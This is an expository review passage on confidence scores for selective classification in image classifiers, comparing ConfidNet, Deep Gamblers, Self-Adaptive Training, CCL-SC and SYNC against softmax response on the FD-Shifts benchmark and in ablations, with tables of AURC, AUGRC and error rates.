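Neither 2019 paper tested its score on natural images from a different source than the training data. A reviewer suggested that Corbière and colleagues train on MNIST and test on SVHN, two very different collections of digits. In their response, published by NeurIPS, they wrote that performance would probably drop. They expected ConfidNet to fail more gracefully than softmax response because it is less overconfident, but offered no experiment.

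In one experiment, Ziyin and colleagues trained a small network to separate two overlapping clusters of artificial data points, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), then added a third cluster at (5, −5) to the test data. Deep Gamblers rejected the new cluster at about the same threshold as the points on the border between the classes. A score based on entropy, which is high when the predicted probabilities are spread evenly, rejected the new cluster only after excluding most of the other data.

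However, this outlier is an easy one. The centre of the new cluster is equally far from both training clusters, so it lies on the continuation of the border, where a network has good reason to be unsure anyway. A cluster at (5, 5) would have been a harder test because it lies far from the border, where a network is likely to be confident.

In the journal version of ConfidNet, Corbière and colleagues also tested transfer from computer-generated to real street scenes. The classifier learns from about 25,000 labelled images from the video game GTA5 and then labels real photographs from the Cityscapes collection. They used ConfidNet for self-training, in which a network labels the new images itself and learns from the labels it is most confident about. A better confidence score should let fewer wrong labels into the training data.

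To score the final network, they divided the overlap between the predicted and true regions for each object class by the total area the two regions cover, and averaged the results over 19 classes. Their full system, ConDA, scored 49.9%, compared with 48.6% for the best earlier method in their table and 45.5% for the adapted network they started from.

The ablation gives some indication of how well the original design works on new data. The simple ConfidNet head, adapted to label pixels, led to a score of 47.6%. Examining the image at several scales raised this to 48.5%. Adding instead the adversarial network, which makes the confidence maps for real and computer-generated scenes more alike, gave 49.0%, and both changes together gave the full method's 49.9%. The simple head was useful, but its score was below those of two earlier self-training methods in the table, one of which selects its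 labels by softmax response. Those methods also differ from ConDA in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the confidence score.

In a more direct comparison, the labels that ConDA selected were correct more often than those selected by softmax response at every coverage. But these labels were for the same real photographs that Corbière and colleagues had used, without their true labels, to adapt the head.

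## The FD-Shifts benchmark: natural shifts, corruptions and unseen classes

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices* (2022), by Jaeger and colleagues, presents FD-Shifts, a benchmark that compares ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and DeVries and Taylor's hint-based method on the same six data sets, then repeats the comparison on test images that differ from the training images. Jaeger and colleagues say nobody had compared the three methods before, although they have much in common. The machine-learning conference ICLR gave the paper an oral presentation in 2023, as one of its top 5% of papers.

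In the FD-Shifts benchmark, no published method beat softmax response across a realistic range of failures. The three learned scores failed to generalise to more complex data, corrupted images or sub-class shift, and they struggled to beat simple baselines even on the data sets from their original papers. The results look considerably worse for the reservation score than for ConfidNet, whose overall result depends heavily on one data set.

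### Six data sets and three kinds of shift

| Data set | Classifier | Training runs | Shifts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Small convolutional network | 5 | New classes |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-13 | 5 | Corruption, new classes |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-13 | 5 | Sub-class, corruption, new classes |
| iWildCam (animals photographed by camera traps) | ResNet-50 | 5 | Sub-class, new classes |
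| BREEDS-Entity-13 (photographs in 13 broad classes) | ResNet-50 | 2 | Sub-class |
| Camelyon-17 (tissue with or without tumour) | ResNet-50 | 10 | Sub-class |

VGG-13 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks with 13 and 50 layers. Camelyon has ten runs because its results varied so much from one to the next.

Three of the data sets come with a sub-class shift. iWildCam has photographs from other cameras, BREEDS has new varieties within each broad class, and Camelyon has tissue from another hospital. For CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues created a sub-class shift by training a classifier on the 20 super-classes, such as a group of related animals, and leaving one random class out of each. The corruption tests damage CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity.

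For new-class shift, a classifier trained on SVHN or one of the CIFAR sets is tested on images from the other collections or from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. On SVHN and iWildCam, Jaeger and colleagues also trained classifiers without a random 40% of the classes, then tested them on those classes. In all these tests they removed the classifier's mistakes on known classes, so a confidence score only has to separate correct predictions from images of new classes. The tests therefore don't measure how well ConfidNet detects mistakes on known classes, which is what it was designed to do.

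For each score, Jaeger and colleagues chose between classifiers trained with and without dropout, and for Deep Gamblers they also chose the payoff. They picked the setting with the lowest AURC on validation images. AURC, which reflects accuracy as well as ranking, is also their main measure of the results. They multiply it by 1,000, so a value of 62.3 means an average selective risk of 6.23% over all coverages.

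### Results on known classes

The table gives AURC × 1,000 for every test without new classes. Lower is better.

| Test images | Softmax response | ConfidNet | Reservation score | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
| iWildCam, sub-class shift | 69.5 | 144 | 88.8 | 100 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 8.30 | 11.0 | 9.71 |
| BREEDS, sub-class shift | 175 | 176 | 185 | 179 |
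| Camelyon | 10.1 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 |
| Camelyon, sub-class shift | 143 | 132 | 218 | 282 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-100, sub-class shift | 230 | 232 | 376 | 241 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 290 | 311 | 327 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 97.5 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.81 | 5.68 | 7.27 |

ConfidNet beats softmax response in five of the twelve tests, the reservation score in three, and DeVries and Taylor's score in one. Outside iWildCam, ConfidNet's losses are small. It trails by less than 4% in all five tests on BREEDS and CIFAR-100, and by less than 1% in three of them. Without iWildCam, ConfidNet would appear to make little difference on most data and to help on some. The reservation score has larger losses, performing 28% worse than softmax response on CIFAR-100 and 34% worse on BREEDS.

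*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices* also counts Monte Carlo dropout as a softmax baseline when it averages the softmax outputs of 50 passes. That version scored 5.23 on CIFAR-10, 81.4 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 4.75 on SVHN. If each comparison uses the better of the two softmax baselines, ConfidNet's only remaining wins are its two on Camelyon, the reservation score has one win left, and DeVries and Taylor's score leads on CIFAR-10 by 0.01. This standard is reasonable for someone who can run each image through the network 50 times, but demanding for ConfidNet, which needs about as much computation as two passes.

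ConfidNet's results depend more on the data set than on the shift. In all six tests with sub-class shift or corruption, it beat softmax response if and only if it also did so on the ordinary test images from that data set. On CIFAR-10, for example, it lowered AURC by 5.3% on ordinary images and 4.5% on corrupted ones, while on CIFAR-100 it gave no gain even on ordinary images. The same pattern holds for the reservation score in five of the six tests, with Camelyon the exception. Six tests are few, and some of the differences are tiny, but the results count against the idea that a head's gains disappear as soon as the images change.

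The reservation score's worst result, 376 against 230 on CIFAR-100 under sub-class shift, looks more like a training failure at certain payoffs than a weakness of the score on unfamiliar varieties. Traub and colleagues later measured the same benchmark with AUGRC. The reservation score, taken from networks with a payoff of 12, got 230 (the match with the earlier 230 is a coincidence), compared with 150 for softmax response. A score taken from the class outputs of Deep Gamblers networks with a payoff of 15 did almost as badly, at 222, but one from networks with a payoff of 10 got 151. The problem did not show up on the validation images, so a user would still have ended up with the bad network.

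### The Camelyon exception

Both methods had their best results on Camelyon. On tissue from the hospitals in the training data, ConfidNet had an AURC of 5.04, half the 10.1 of softmax response, and the reservation score had an even lower AURC of 4.08. On tissue from another hospital, ConfidNet had the lowest AURC of all the scores tested on convolutional networks, but its advantage over softmax response shrank from 50% to 8%. The reservation score did much worse than softmax response there, with an AURC of 218 against 143.

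ConfidNet plausibly does well here because Camelyon is the only two-class problem in the benchmark, and with two classes the theoretical flaws of the true class probability disappear. Having two classes also limits the information in the softmax output. The two probabilities sum to one, so softmax response and entropy rank the images identically, and both scored 10.1. ConfidNet works from the network's features and can use information that the softmax probabilities leave out.

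ConfidNet's gain on Camelyon also seems to come from better ranking. According to Traub and colleagues' list of settings, softmax response and ConfidNet both used dropout-trained classifiers on this data set. Those classifiers were right about 94% of the time, and softmax response had a failure AUROC of 89% on them. If ConfidNet's classifiers were equally accurate, its AUGRC would imply a failure AUROC of roughly 95%. That gain of about six points is much larger than the half a point or so that Corbière and colleagues reported on most of their own data sets.

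The reservation score is harder to explain, because its payoff of 2.2 is too high for the betting argument to apply to two classes. When Traub and colleagues used AUGRC as the selection criterion, they got an even higher payoff of 6, and the reservation score still tied for first place on the ordinary test images. Softmax response from Deep Gamblers networks, averaged over dropout passes, did nearly as well on those images, at 4.30, so the gain more likely comes from the changed training than from the extra output.

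Camelyon was run ten times, more than any other test in the benchmark, because its results are so unstable. The main table nevertheless gives averages without error bars. Camelyon is also only one medical data set. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* notes that in a later medical benchmark, no score beat softmax response across all sources of failure.

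### Better ranking on a worse classifier

On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet ranked predictions better than softmax response but had a worse AURC. Its failure AUROC was 88.9%, against 87.4% for softmax response, but its classifier's accuracy was only 73.3%, against 75.1%.

At first sight this makes no sense, because ConfidNet leaves the classifier's predictions alone. The difference comes from the choice of dropout. On CIFAR-100, the validation images favoured a dropout-trained classifier for ConfidNet and one trained without dropout for softmax response. Jaeger and colleagues' separate study of rounding errors happens to report softmax response on a dropout-trained classifier, with an accuracy that matches ConfidNet's:

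| | Softmax response, no dropout | Softmax response, dropout training | ConfidNet, dropout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.1% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Failure AUROC | 87.4% | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| AURC × 1,000 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 72.7 |

ConfidNet lowered AURC by 6%, from 77.4 to 72.7, on what appears to be the same classifier. Corbière and colleagues had reported a 4% reduction on CIFAR-100, so an independent group found at least as large a gain with a different network. But a user of softmax response could choose the more accurate classifier, which lowered AURC more than adding ConfidNet's confidence head did.

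AUGRC is the sum of a ranking term and a term that depends only on the error rate, so it shows the trade-off between ranking and accuracy explicitly. Multiplied by 1,000, the ranking term is 23.6 for softmax response without dropout and 21.7 for ConfidNet, while the error-rate terms are 31.0 and 35.6. Relative to softmax response, ConfidNet's better ranking lowered its AUGRC by 1.9 points, but its weaker classifier raised it by 4.6.

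Jaeger and colleagues could have put the ConfidNet head on the better classifier but did not, presumably because ConfidNet did worse there on the validation images. A network trained without dropout may fit its training images more closely, which would leave the head with even fewer errors to learn from. This is a guess, but it fits the shortage of training errors that Corbière and colleagues describe.

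The comparison with Monte Carlo dropout gives a similar result. Corbière and colleagues had reported that ConfidNet had a higher failure AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But averaging 50 passes also made the classifier more accurate, and Monte Carlo dropout had the lower, better AURC on both datasets, at 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100 and 5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10. The journal version of the ConfidNet paper also reports a better AURC for Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100, despite ConfidNet's higher AUROC.

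### Images of classes the network has never seen

New-class tests produce high AURC values even for good confidence scores. If half the images belong to new classes, even a perfect classifier gets half the answers wrong, and a perfect ordering would still have an AURC of 153 on this scale. A difference of a few points in the table below can therefore matter more than it seems. The table also adds another baseline, the highest raw class value before the softmax.

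| Training data → new classes | Highest raw value | Softmax response | ConfidNet | Reservation score | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam → held-out classes | 240 | 217 | 214 | 246 | 234 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 318 | 312 | 321 | 325 | 332 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 544 | 533 | 552 | 520 | 617 |
| CIFAR-100 → TinyImageNet | 270 | 321 | 285 | 291 | 338 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 221 | 226 | 224 | 243 | 226 |
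| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 421 | 429 | 427 | 422 | 420 |
| CIFAR-10 → TinyImageNet | 191 | 198 | 197 | 195 | 195 |
| SVHN → held-out classes | 131 | 132 | 132 | 124 | 154 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 52.2 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 52.4 | 55.7 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-100 | 53.0 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 53.1 | 57.7 |
| SVHN → TinyImageNet | 52.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 | 53.4 | 55.4 |

The reservation score does better on unseen classes than on the other shifts. It beats softmax response in eight of the eleven tests, and it has the lowest AURC of all the scores on convolutional networks when a CIFAR-100 classifier is tested on house numbers. ConfidNet beats softmax response in five tests, loses in five and ties in one. DeVries and Taylor designed their score to detect new classes, but it beats softmax response in only three tests. It has the best result of all the scores, by one point, when a CIFAR-10 classifier is tested on house numbers.

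The reservation score's advantage is less impressive because the highest raw class value beats the score in nine of the eleven tests and needs no special training. Softmax keeps only the differences between the raw values and discards their overall size. Jaeger and colleagues cite the argument that this size carries information about whether an image is familiar, and a network can produce small values for every class for an unfamiliar image. The abstention output may pick up some of the same signal, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

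The raw value never beats softmax response in the twelve tests on known classes, and on iWildCam it scores 90.2 against 62.3 (lower is better). The reservation score behaves in much the same way. It does well on images that look nothing like the training data but poorly on the classifier's ordinary mistakes, except on CIFAR-10 and Camelyon. For anyone who expects both kinds of failure, the choice of score depends on how common each will be in use, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

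### When softmax response rounds to one

Jaeger and colleagues found a flaw in how researchers usually compute softmax response, which has probably made some learned scores look better than they are. The standard 32-bit number format has no values between about 0.99999994 and 1, so the softmax response of a very confident prediction is rounded to exactly 1. This happens once the highest raw value is about 17 above the others. All such predictions then tie, so softmax response can no longer rank them by how doubtful they are.

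Rounding to 32 bits does little harm on the convolutional networks. On SVHN, 17% of predictions round to one, but failure AUROC drops only from 92.87% to 92.81%, and AURC rises by about 1%, from 4.850 to 4.902. ConfidNet's AURC lead over softmax response on SVHN is 0.04, slightly less than that rise, and the AURC gain that Corbière and colleagues reported on SVHN was also about 1%. On the CIFAR sets, rounding changes AURC by less than 0.1%, so it can't account for ConfidNet's gains there.

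Storing the raw values at 16 bits to save disk space does far more harm. On CIFAR-10, it raises the AURC of softmax response from 5.62 to 8.35. Compared with that baseline, ConfidNet's 5.32 would look like a 36% improvement instead of 5%.

Rounding affects more accurate networks even at 32 bits, because nearly all their confidence scores are close to one. Jaeger and colleagues also tested a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, a newer architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-10, 82% of its confidence scores rounded to one, and failure AUROC fell from 94.90% to 85.85%. On BREEDS it fell from 94.35% to 88.88%. A learned score could therefore appear nine points better than softmax response at that precision without adding any information to the raw values.

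Converting the raw values to 64-bit numbers before applying the softmax fixes this problem, as does dividing them by a temperature first. Jaeger and colleagues used the 64-bit conversion in their benchmark, so the problem does not affect their results for softmax response.

### Was it a fair test?

Reimplemented methods can easily perform worse than they did for their inventors, so Jaeger and colleagues ran a reproduction study for every baseline and gave reasons for each setting that differed from the original. They concluded that faulty code caused none of the effects they report. They left out the method OpenHybrid because they couldn't reproduce its published results even with the original code.

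Such checks can show that the code works, but not that the settings suit a new data set. The clearest doubt is about iWildCam, where Jaeger and colleagues trained ConfidNet's head for 5 epochs and fine-tuned the copied encoder for 3. In Corbière's thesis, the head alone trains for 100 epochs. An epoch contains more updates on iWildCam than on the CIFAR sets because iWildCam has more training images, but nowhere near twenty times as many updates.

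ConfidNet's result on iWildCam also looks as if the confidence head hadn't learned its task. If its classifier had the same 76% accuracy as the dropout-trained networks, its AUGRC implies a failure AUROC of about 71%, compared with 87.5% for softmax response on those networks. A head that had only learned to copy softmax response would have done much better. Longer training might have fixed this, or the head might have overfitted, but a training curve would be needed to tell which. The benchmark's largest piece of evidence against ConfidNet comes from this one configuration.

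Jaeger and colleagues tried only four to seven values of the Deep Gamblers payoff on each data set, whereas Ziyin and colleagues searched 40 on CIFAR-10. A finer search would probably have helped the reservation score a little. On SVHN, Ziyin and colleagues found the reservation score ahead of softmax response, but in FD-Shifts it is 17% behind. FD-Shifts also used a small convolutional network there instead of a version of VGG-16, so the payoff may not explain the difference.

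BREEDS has only two training runs, too few to draw conclusions from the gaps between ConfidNet and softmax response (8.30 against 8.19, and 176 against 175). The reservation score's 11.0 is harder to attribute to chance, but two runs aren't enough to rule chance out.

The biggest gap in the design is that none of the three learned methods was run with the vision transformer. Jaeger and colleagues say that their convolutional results don't represent the state of the art. The transformer cut the AURC of softmax response on CIFAR-100 from 70.2 to 14.2, mostly because it was more accurate, and no change of confidence score in the table has nearly as large an effect. Their conclusions about the learned scores therefore come only from fairly small convolutional networks. A later benchmark that builds on FD-Shifts, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and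 Training Paradigm Shifts*, combines all three training methods with vision transformers.

These problems mostly make the learned scores look worse than they might with more care, but they don't support the claim that the gains generalise. A score that does worse than softmax response unless it is carefully retuned for each data set is at a disadvantage, because softmax response has nothing to tune.

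### Does the critique of AURC change the result?

Traub and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Jaeger's, proposed AUGRC because AURC penalises very confident errors so heavily. They applied both measures to thirteen confidence scores on FD-Shifts. The table shows the rank of each score on the ordinary test images, first under AURC and then under AUGRC:

| Data set | Softmax response | ConfidNet | Reservation score | DeVries and Taylor |
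|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 5 → 5 | 13 → 13 | 12 → 12 | 11 → 11 |
| BREEDS | 6 → 4 | 10 → 7 | 12 → 13 | 11 → 11 |
| Camelyon | 9 → 9 | 5 → 5 | 1 → 1 | 13 → 13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 → 3 | 9 → 10 | 12 → 11 | 13 → 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 → 12 | 9 → 6 | 8 → 3 | 4 → 5 |
| SVHN | 8 → 6 | 5 → 5 | 12 → 12 | 13 → 13 |

AUGRC does not reverse the order between softmax response and any of the three learned scores on any of the six data sets. The only large change in rank is on CIFAR-10, where the reservation score rises from eighth to third, but it was already ahead of softmax response there. Its AUGRC (again × 1,000) is 4.40, against 4.93 for softmax response. That is a lead of 11%, compared with 4% in Jaeger and colleagues' AURC figures.

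Results under sub-class shift and corruption are nearly as stable. ConfidNet still ranks first on Camelyon tissue from another hospital and last on iWildCam photographs from other cameras. Under AUGRC, ConfidNet ties with softmax response on BREEDS, and DeVries and Taylor's score ties with it on CIFAR-100, whereas both had narrowly lost before.

The new-class tests show most clearly how AURC exaggerated differences between confidence scores. When a CIFAR-10 classifier saw CIFAR-100 images, the reservation score had a worse AURC than softmax response, 243 against 226. In AUGRC the gap is only 167 to 166, so most of the apparent failure must have come from a small number of errors near the top of the ranking. Switching to AUGRC can also reduce a learned score's advantage. ConfidNet's best new-class result, on CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet, shrinks from 285 against 321 to 200 against 203.

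The critique therefore improves the reservation score's standing on CIFAR-10 but doesn't change the overall conclusion. Traub and colleagues also conclude from their own table that no score consistently beats softmax response across all the experiments, though Monte Carlo dropout improves on it in most settings.

AURC may also be worth keeping for some uses, because a cautious user wants low coverage, and Rabanser and Papernot describe AUGRC as a way to reduce a bias towards it. For example, a hospital that lets a classifier decide only the clearest tenth of its cases cares a great deal about errors in that tenth. For such a user, the reservation score's confident errors on CIFAR-10 are a defect, except for any that come from wrong labels in the test set, as Traub and colleagues suspect some do.

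The agreement between the two measures is also weaker evidence than agreement between two separate benchmarks would be. Traub and colleagues reused Jaeger and colleagues' experimental setup and only re-scored existing results, so any undertrained head or badly chosen payoff in the original experiments remains. To check whether the rankings were stable, they redrew the test images 500 times, but they averaged each result over the same few training runs. The rankings would therefore probably be similar on a different sample of test images, but the check didn't cover retraining the networks. Variation between training runs is the larger concern on BREEDS, which had two runs, and on Camelyon, where results varied so much that Jaeger and colleagues used ten.

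## Ablations that separate the learned score from the changed training

When Deep Gamblers, SelectiveNet or Self-Adaptive Training beats the softmax response of an ordinary classifier, the gain could come from the changed training or the new score. An ablation, which removes one part of a method to find out what it contributes, can separate the two. Here, one can rank the same network's predictions by softmax response instead of the learned score and compare the results.

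A full comparison needs an ordinary classifier with its predictions ranked by softmax response, and a network trained to abstain with its predictions ranked twice, once by softmax response and once by its own learned score. The two softmax-response rankings differ only in how the network was trained, and the abstaining network's two rankings differ only in the score.

### Discarding the abstention output

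In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) trained networks with SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training, then ranked the predictions by softmax response instead of the selection head or abstention output. Their data included ImageNet, smaller subsets of it, and photographs of cars and of food. Softmax response gave lower selective risk than the learned scores, without extra computation. They concluded that the earlier methods had succeeded by training classifiers that generalise better, and that the classifier itself should determine which predictions to reject.

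They also added a term to the training loss, borrowed from semi-supervised learning (training on partly unlabelled data):

loss = Self-Adaptive Training loss + β × entropy of the predicted probabilities

Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11. The term therefore rewards the network for putting more of the probability on one class.

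Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification*, reprint two of the ImageNet results. Self-Adaptive Training with its own abstention output had a 6.82% error rate at 50% coverage. With the entropy term and softmax response, the rate fell to 5.57%, a reduction of 18%. At full coverage the two systems had almost equal error rates, 27.41% and 27.27%, so nearly all of the improvement came from better ranking.

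Wu and colleagues' own experiments on CIFAR-100 separate the effect of the entropy term from that of the swap, which this pair of results doesn't. At 50% coverage, the swap alone lowered the error rate of Self-Adaptive Training from 4.32% to 4.10%, and adding the entropy term lowered it to 4.08%. At 80% coverage, the term raised the error rate very slightly. Its small effect is not surprising, because they had set β to 0.001 in these experiments after tuning.

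### Adding the ordinary classifier

Wu and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier with the same network, image distortions and training schedule, which completes the comparison. These are their error rates on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs:

| Coverage | Ordinary training, softmax response | Deep Gamblers, softmax response | Deep Gamblers, reservation score | Self-Adaptive Training, softmax response | Self-Adaptive Training, abstention output |
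|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27.19% | 27.12% | 27.12% | 26.98% | 26.98% |
| 90% | 21.86% | 21.72% | 21.84% | 21.59% | 21.68% |
| 70% | 12.28% | 12.05% | 12.81% | 11.83% | 12.11% |
| 50% | 4.36% | 4.40% | 5.48% | 4.10% | 4.32% |
| 30% | 1.29% | 1.68% | 2.07% | 0.96% | 1.21% |
| 10% | 0.58% | 0.74% | 1.28% | 0.42% | 0.48% |

For both methods, softmax response beats the learned score at every coverage below 100%, as Feng and colleagues found. At 50% coverage, the Deep Gamblers networks make about 274 errors on the 5,000 accepted images when the reservation score ranks them and 220 when softmax response does.

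But the ordinary classifier let through 218 errors, so Deep Gamblers training didn't reduce errors at that coverage, and it slightly increased them at lower coverages. Self-Adaptive Training did better, with about 205 errors, though the difference from the ordinary classifier is not much larger than the variation between runs. The table supports Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the gains don't come from the learned scores. It gives much less support to their conclusion that the gains come from a better classifier, because full-coverage error fell by only 0.07 percentage points with Deep Gamblers and 0.21 with Self-Adaptive Training.

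Where did the large gains in the original papers go? On CIFAR-10, the softmax baseline that Ziyin and colleagues had borrowed from the SelectiveNet paper had a full-coverage error of 6.79%. Huang and colleagues likewise took all the competing results from earlier papers, and credited their own lead over Deep Gamblers to the use of the network's past predictions in training. When Wu and colleagues trained the baseline themselves, its error was 6.25%, slightly better than the 6.34% of their Deep Gamblers networks. The rest of the comparison changes with it:

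| CIFAR-10 error at 90% coverage | Softmax baseline | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 2.89% | 2.19% | 1.93% |
| Retrained by Wu and colleagues | 2.19% | 2.26% | 2.35% |

The baseline now matches the figure that Deep Gamblers first reported, and both abstention methods perform worse than it. Self-Adaptive Training did worse for Wu and colleagues than for its inventors, possibly because Wu and colleagues' settings suited it less well. Still, much of the published advantage evidently came from a newer training run rather than from the loss.

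Replacing the learned score with softmax response does not always help. On CIFAR-10, the Deep Gamblers networks had slightly lower error at 90% coverage with the learned reservation score (2.26%) than with softmax response (2.37%). On CelebA, where the networks classified celebrity portraits as "attractive" or not, the better score depended on coverage. Softmax response had lower error at 80% coverage (13.43% against 14.36%), but the reservation score had lower error at 20% coverage (1.10% against 1.65%). The reservation score's 1.10% was also below the ordinary classifier's 1.45%.

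Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra output becomes harder to learn as the number of classes grows, which would explain why the swap helps more on CIFAR-100 than on CelebA. Another possible reason is the coin-flip flaw in the ideal reservation. With the payoff of 4.6 they used on CIFAR-100, even a four-way tie would count as perfectly safe. This would put errors at the very top of the ranking, where the reservation score does worst in relative terms. This explanation is a guess, because trained networks may not behave like the ideal.

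### Softmax response is not fixed either

The choice of training loss can make softmax response much worse at ranking predictions, even when accuracy hardly changes. Wu and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with focal loss, a popular calibration method that gives less weight to examples the network already gets right. Full-coverage error was 28.08%, less than a percentage point above the ordinary classifier's. At 10% coverage, error was 5.05%, almost nine times the ordinary classifier's 0.58%.

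*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) makes the related objection that softmax response depends on the overall scale of the raw class values. For example, an image with raw values 2, 0 and 0 has a softmax response of 0.79, and one with 1.4, 0 and −10 has a response of 0.80, so the second ranks higher. Doubling all the raw values changes the responses to 0.96 and 0.94, so the first ranks higher. The paper instead proposes scores based on margins between the raw values. In the example, the margin between the top two values is larger for the first image at any scale.

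A training method that only makes the raw values larger or smaller could therefore change the softmax ranking, and the ablation would count this as an effect of training. That effect might disappear after a simple adjustment to the finished network's raw values, which *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* shows can repair a poor softmax ranking without retraining. None of the ablations here adjusts both networks this way before comparing them. Doing so would be a stricter test of whether the classifier learns anything from abstention training.

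### Changing the features and keeping softmax response

Because of Feng and colleagues' result, Wu and colleagues focused on improving the features instead of designing a selection head. Their method, CCL-SC, ranks predictions by softmax response.

The method uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give some pairs of images similar features and other pairs different ones. For a training image of a cat, it moves the features towards those of images the network correctly classifies as cats and away from those of images it wrongly classifies as cats. The loss weights each image by its softmax response, so training puts the most emphasis on images that the network is confident about but represents badly. Since a batch contains few errors, the method stores the features of recent correct and incorrect predictions in two queues, each holding between 300 and 10,000 entries depending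 on the data set.

Like a confidence head, the method uses the classifier's training errors, but it uses them to shape the features rather than to train a score. It presumably also runs short of errors as the network fits its training images, although the queues keep old errors in use for longer.

Wu and colleagues justify the approach with a theorem that bounds a selective classifier's expected loss on new images. The bound is the loss on the training images plus a penalty that grows with the spread of features within each class and shrinks with the number of training images. Tighter classes therefore give a better guarantee. They measured this spread during training on CIFAR-100 and found that the methods ranked in the same order by spread as by selective risk. The theorem assumes that new images come from the same source as the training images.

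Most of CCL-SC's gain on CIFAR-100 comes from its more accurate classifier. At 60% coverage, its error rate was 6.83%, against 7.71% for the ordinary classifier, which is about 53 fewer errors among the 6,000 accepted images. But it already made 64 fewer errors on the full 10,000. Rejecting the 4,000 least confident predictions removed about 2,245 errors under CCL-SC and 2,256 under ordinary training. CCL-SC's ranking is still a little better, because it removed almost as many errors from a smaller total.

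Wu and colleagues anticipated this objection on ImageNet, where they compared CCL-SC with the figures that Feng and colleagues had published for Self-Adaptive Training with the entropy term and softmax response. They added a version of CCL-SC trained for 100 epochs instead of 150, whose accuracy was about the same as the competitor's:

| Coverage | Self-Adaptive Training with entropy term, softmax response | CCL-SC | CCL-SC, 100 epochs |
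|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27.27% | 26.26% | 27.31% |
| 80% | 16.83% | 15.76% | 16.78% |
| 50% | 5.57% | 4.79% | 5.33% |
| 20% | 1.35% | 1.22% | 1.23% |
| 10% | 0.55% | 0.72% | 0.68% |

Matching the accuracy cut the lead at 50% coverage from 0.78 points to 0.24. Some improvement in ranking remains in the middle of the coverage range, but none at the lowest coverage. The match is imperfect because stopping training earlier may have changed the ranking as well as the accuracy, but more papers should include this comparison. The ImageNet table has no classifier trained with plain cross-entropy, so it can't show how much any of these training methods improves on that baseline.

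Ablation results are mixed for CCL-SC's central idea, learning from the classifier's mistakes. Replacing the misclassified images with random images of other classes raised error on CIFAR-100 at 60% coverage from 6.83% to 7.34%. At 40% coverage, error fell from 2.29% to 2.19%, well within the variation between runs. Learning from mistakes seems to help at high coverage, where the system must still handle many doubtful images, but not at lower coverage.

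### Training the selection head to agree with softmax response

Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, draw the opposite lesson from the same finding. If softmax response ranks better than SelectiveNet's selection head, they reason, the head should learn from it. They add a term to SelectiveNet's loss, where g is the head's output:

SYNC term = μ × (g − softmax response^γ)²

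The weight μ sets how strongly the term pushes g to match its target, which is the softmax response raised to the power γ. A softmax response of 0.9 becomes a target of 0.95 with γ = 0.5 and 0.77 with γ = 2.5. The term also acts on the class outputs, pulling the softmax response towards g.

Mishra and colleagues ran the swap on all three methods. Each cell gives the error rate at 50% coverage with the learned score and then with softmax response:

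| Data set | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | SYNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10.38% → 4.18% | 13.54% → 4.40% | 3.96% → 3.52% |
| ImageNet-100 (a hundred ImageNet classes) | 5.51% → 4.51% | 18.85% → 6.17% | 3.25% → 5.60% |
| Stanford Cars | 15.53% → 15.43% | 21.76% → 14.42% | 15.26% → 15.17% |

The ImageNet-100 result is the best evidence in this group of papers that a learned score can beat softmax response on the same network. Selecting with SYNC's head left 42% fewer errors than softmax response at 50% coverage, and fewer errors at every coverage from 90% down to 20%. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of images made softmax response better calibrated during training, and so a better training signal for the head.

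That explanation is hard to reconcile with the loss. Raising softmax response to any positive power preserves its order, so a head that fitted its target perfectly would rank images exactly as softmax response does. Anything the head adds must come from the rest of SelectiveNet's loss or from errors in fitting the target. Mishra and colleagues attribute SelectiveNet's weakness to training accuracy near 100%, which leaves little information in the training loss about which images are hard. But softmax response is also close to one on images the network has fitted, so the new target ought to have the same weakness.

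Part of SYNC's lead also comes from a weaker baseline. Softmax response had an error rate of 5.60% on the SYNC network but 4.51% on the SelectiveNet network, which suggests that the added term harmed the softmax ranking. SYNC's head still beats softmax response on the SelectiveNet network at 50% coverage, but its lead shrinks to 28%. At 20% coverage, SelectiveNet with softmax response has the lower error rate, at 0.93% against 1.27% for SYNC's head.

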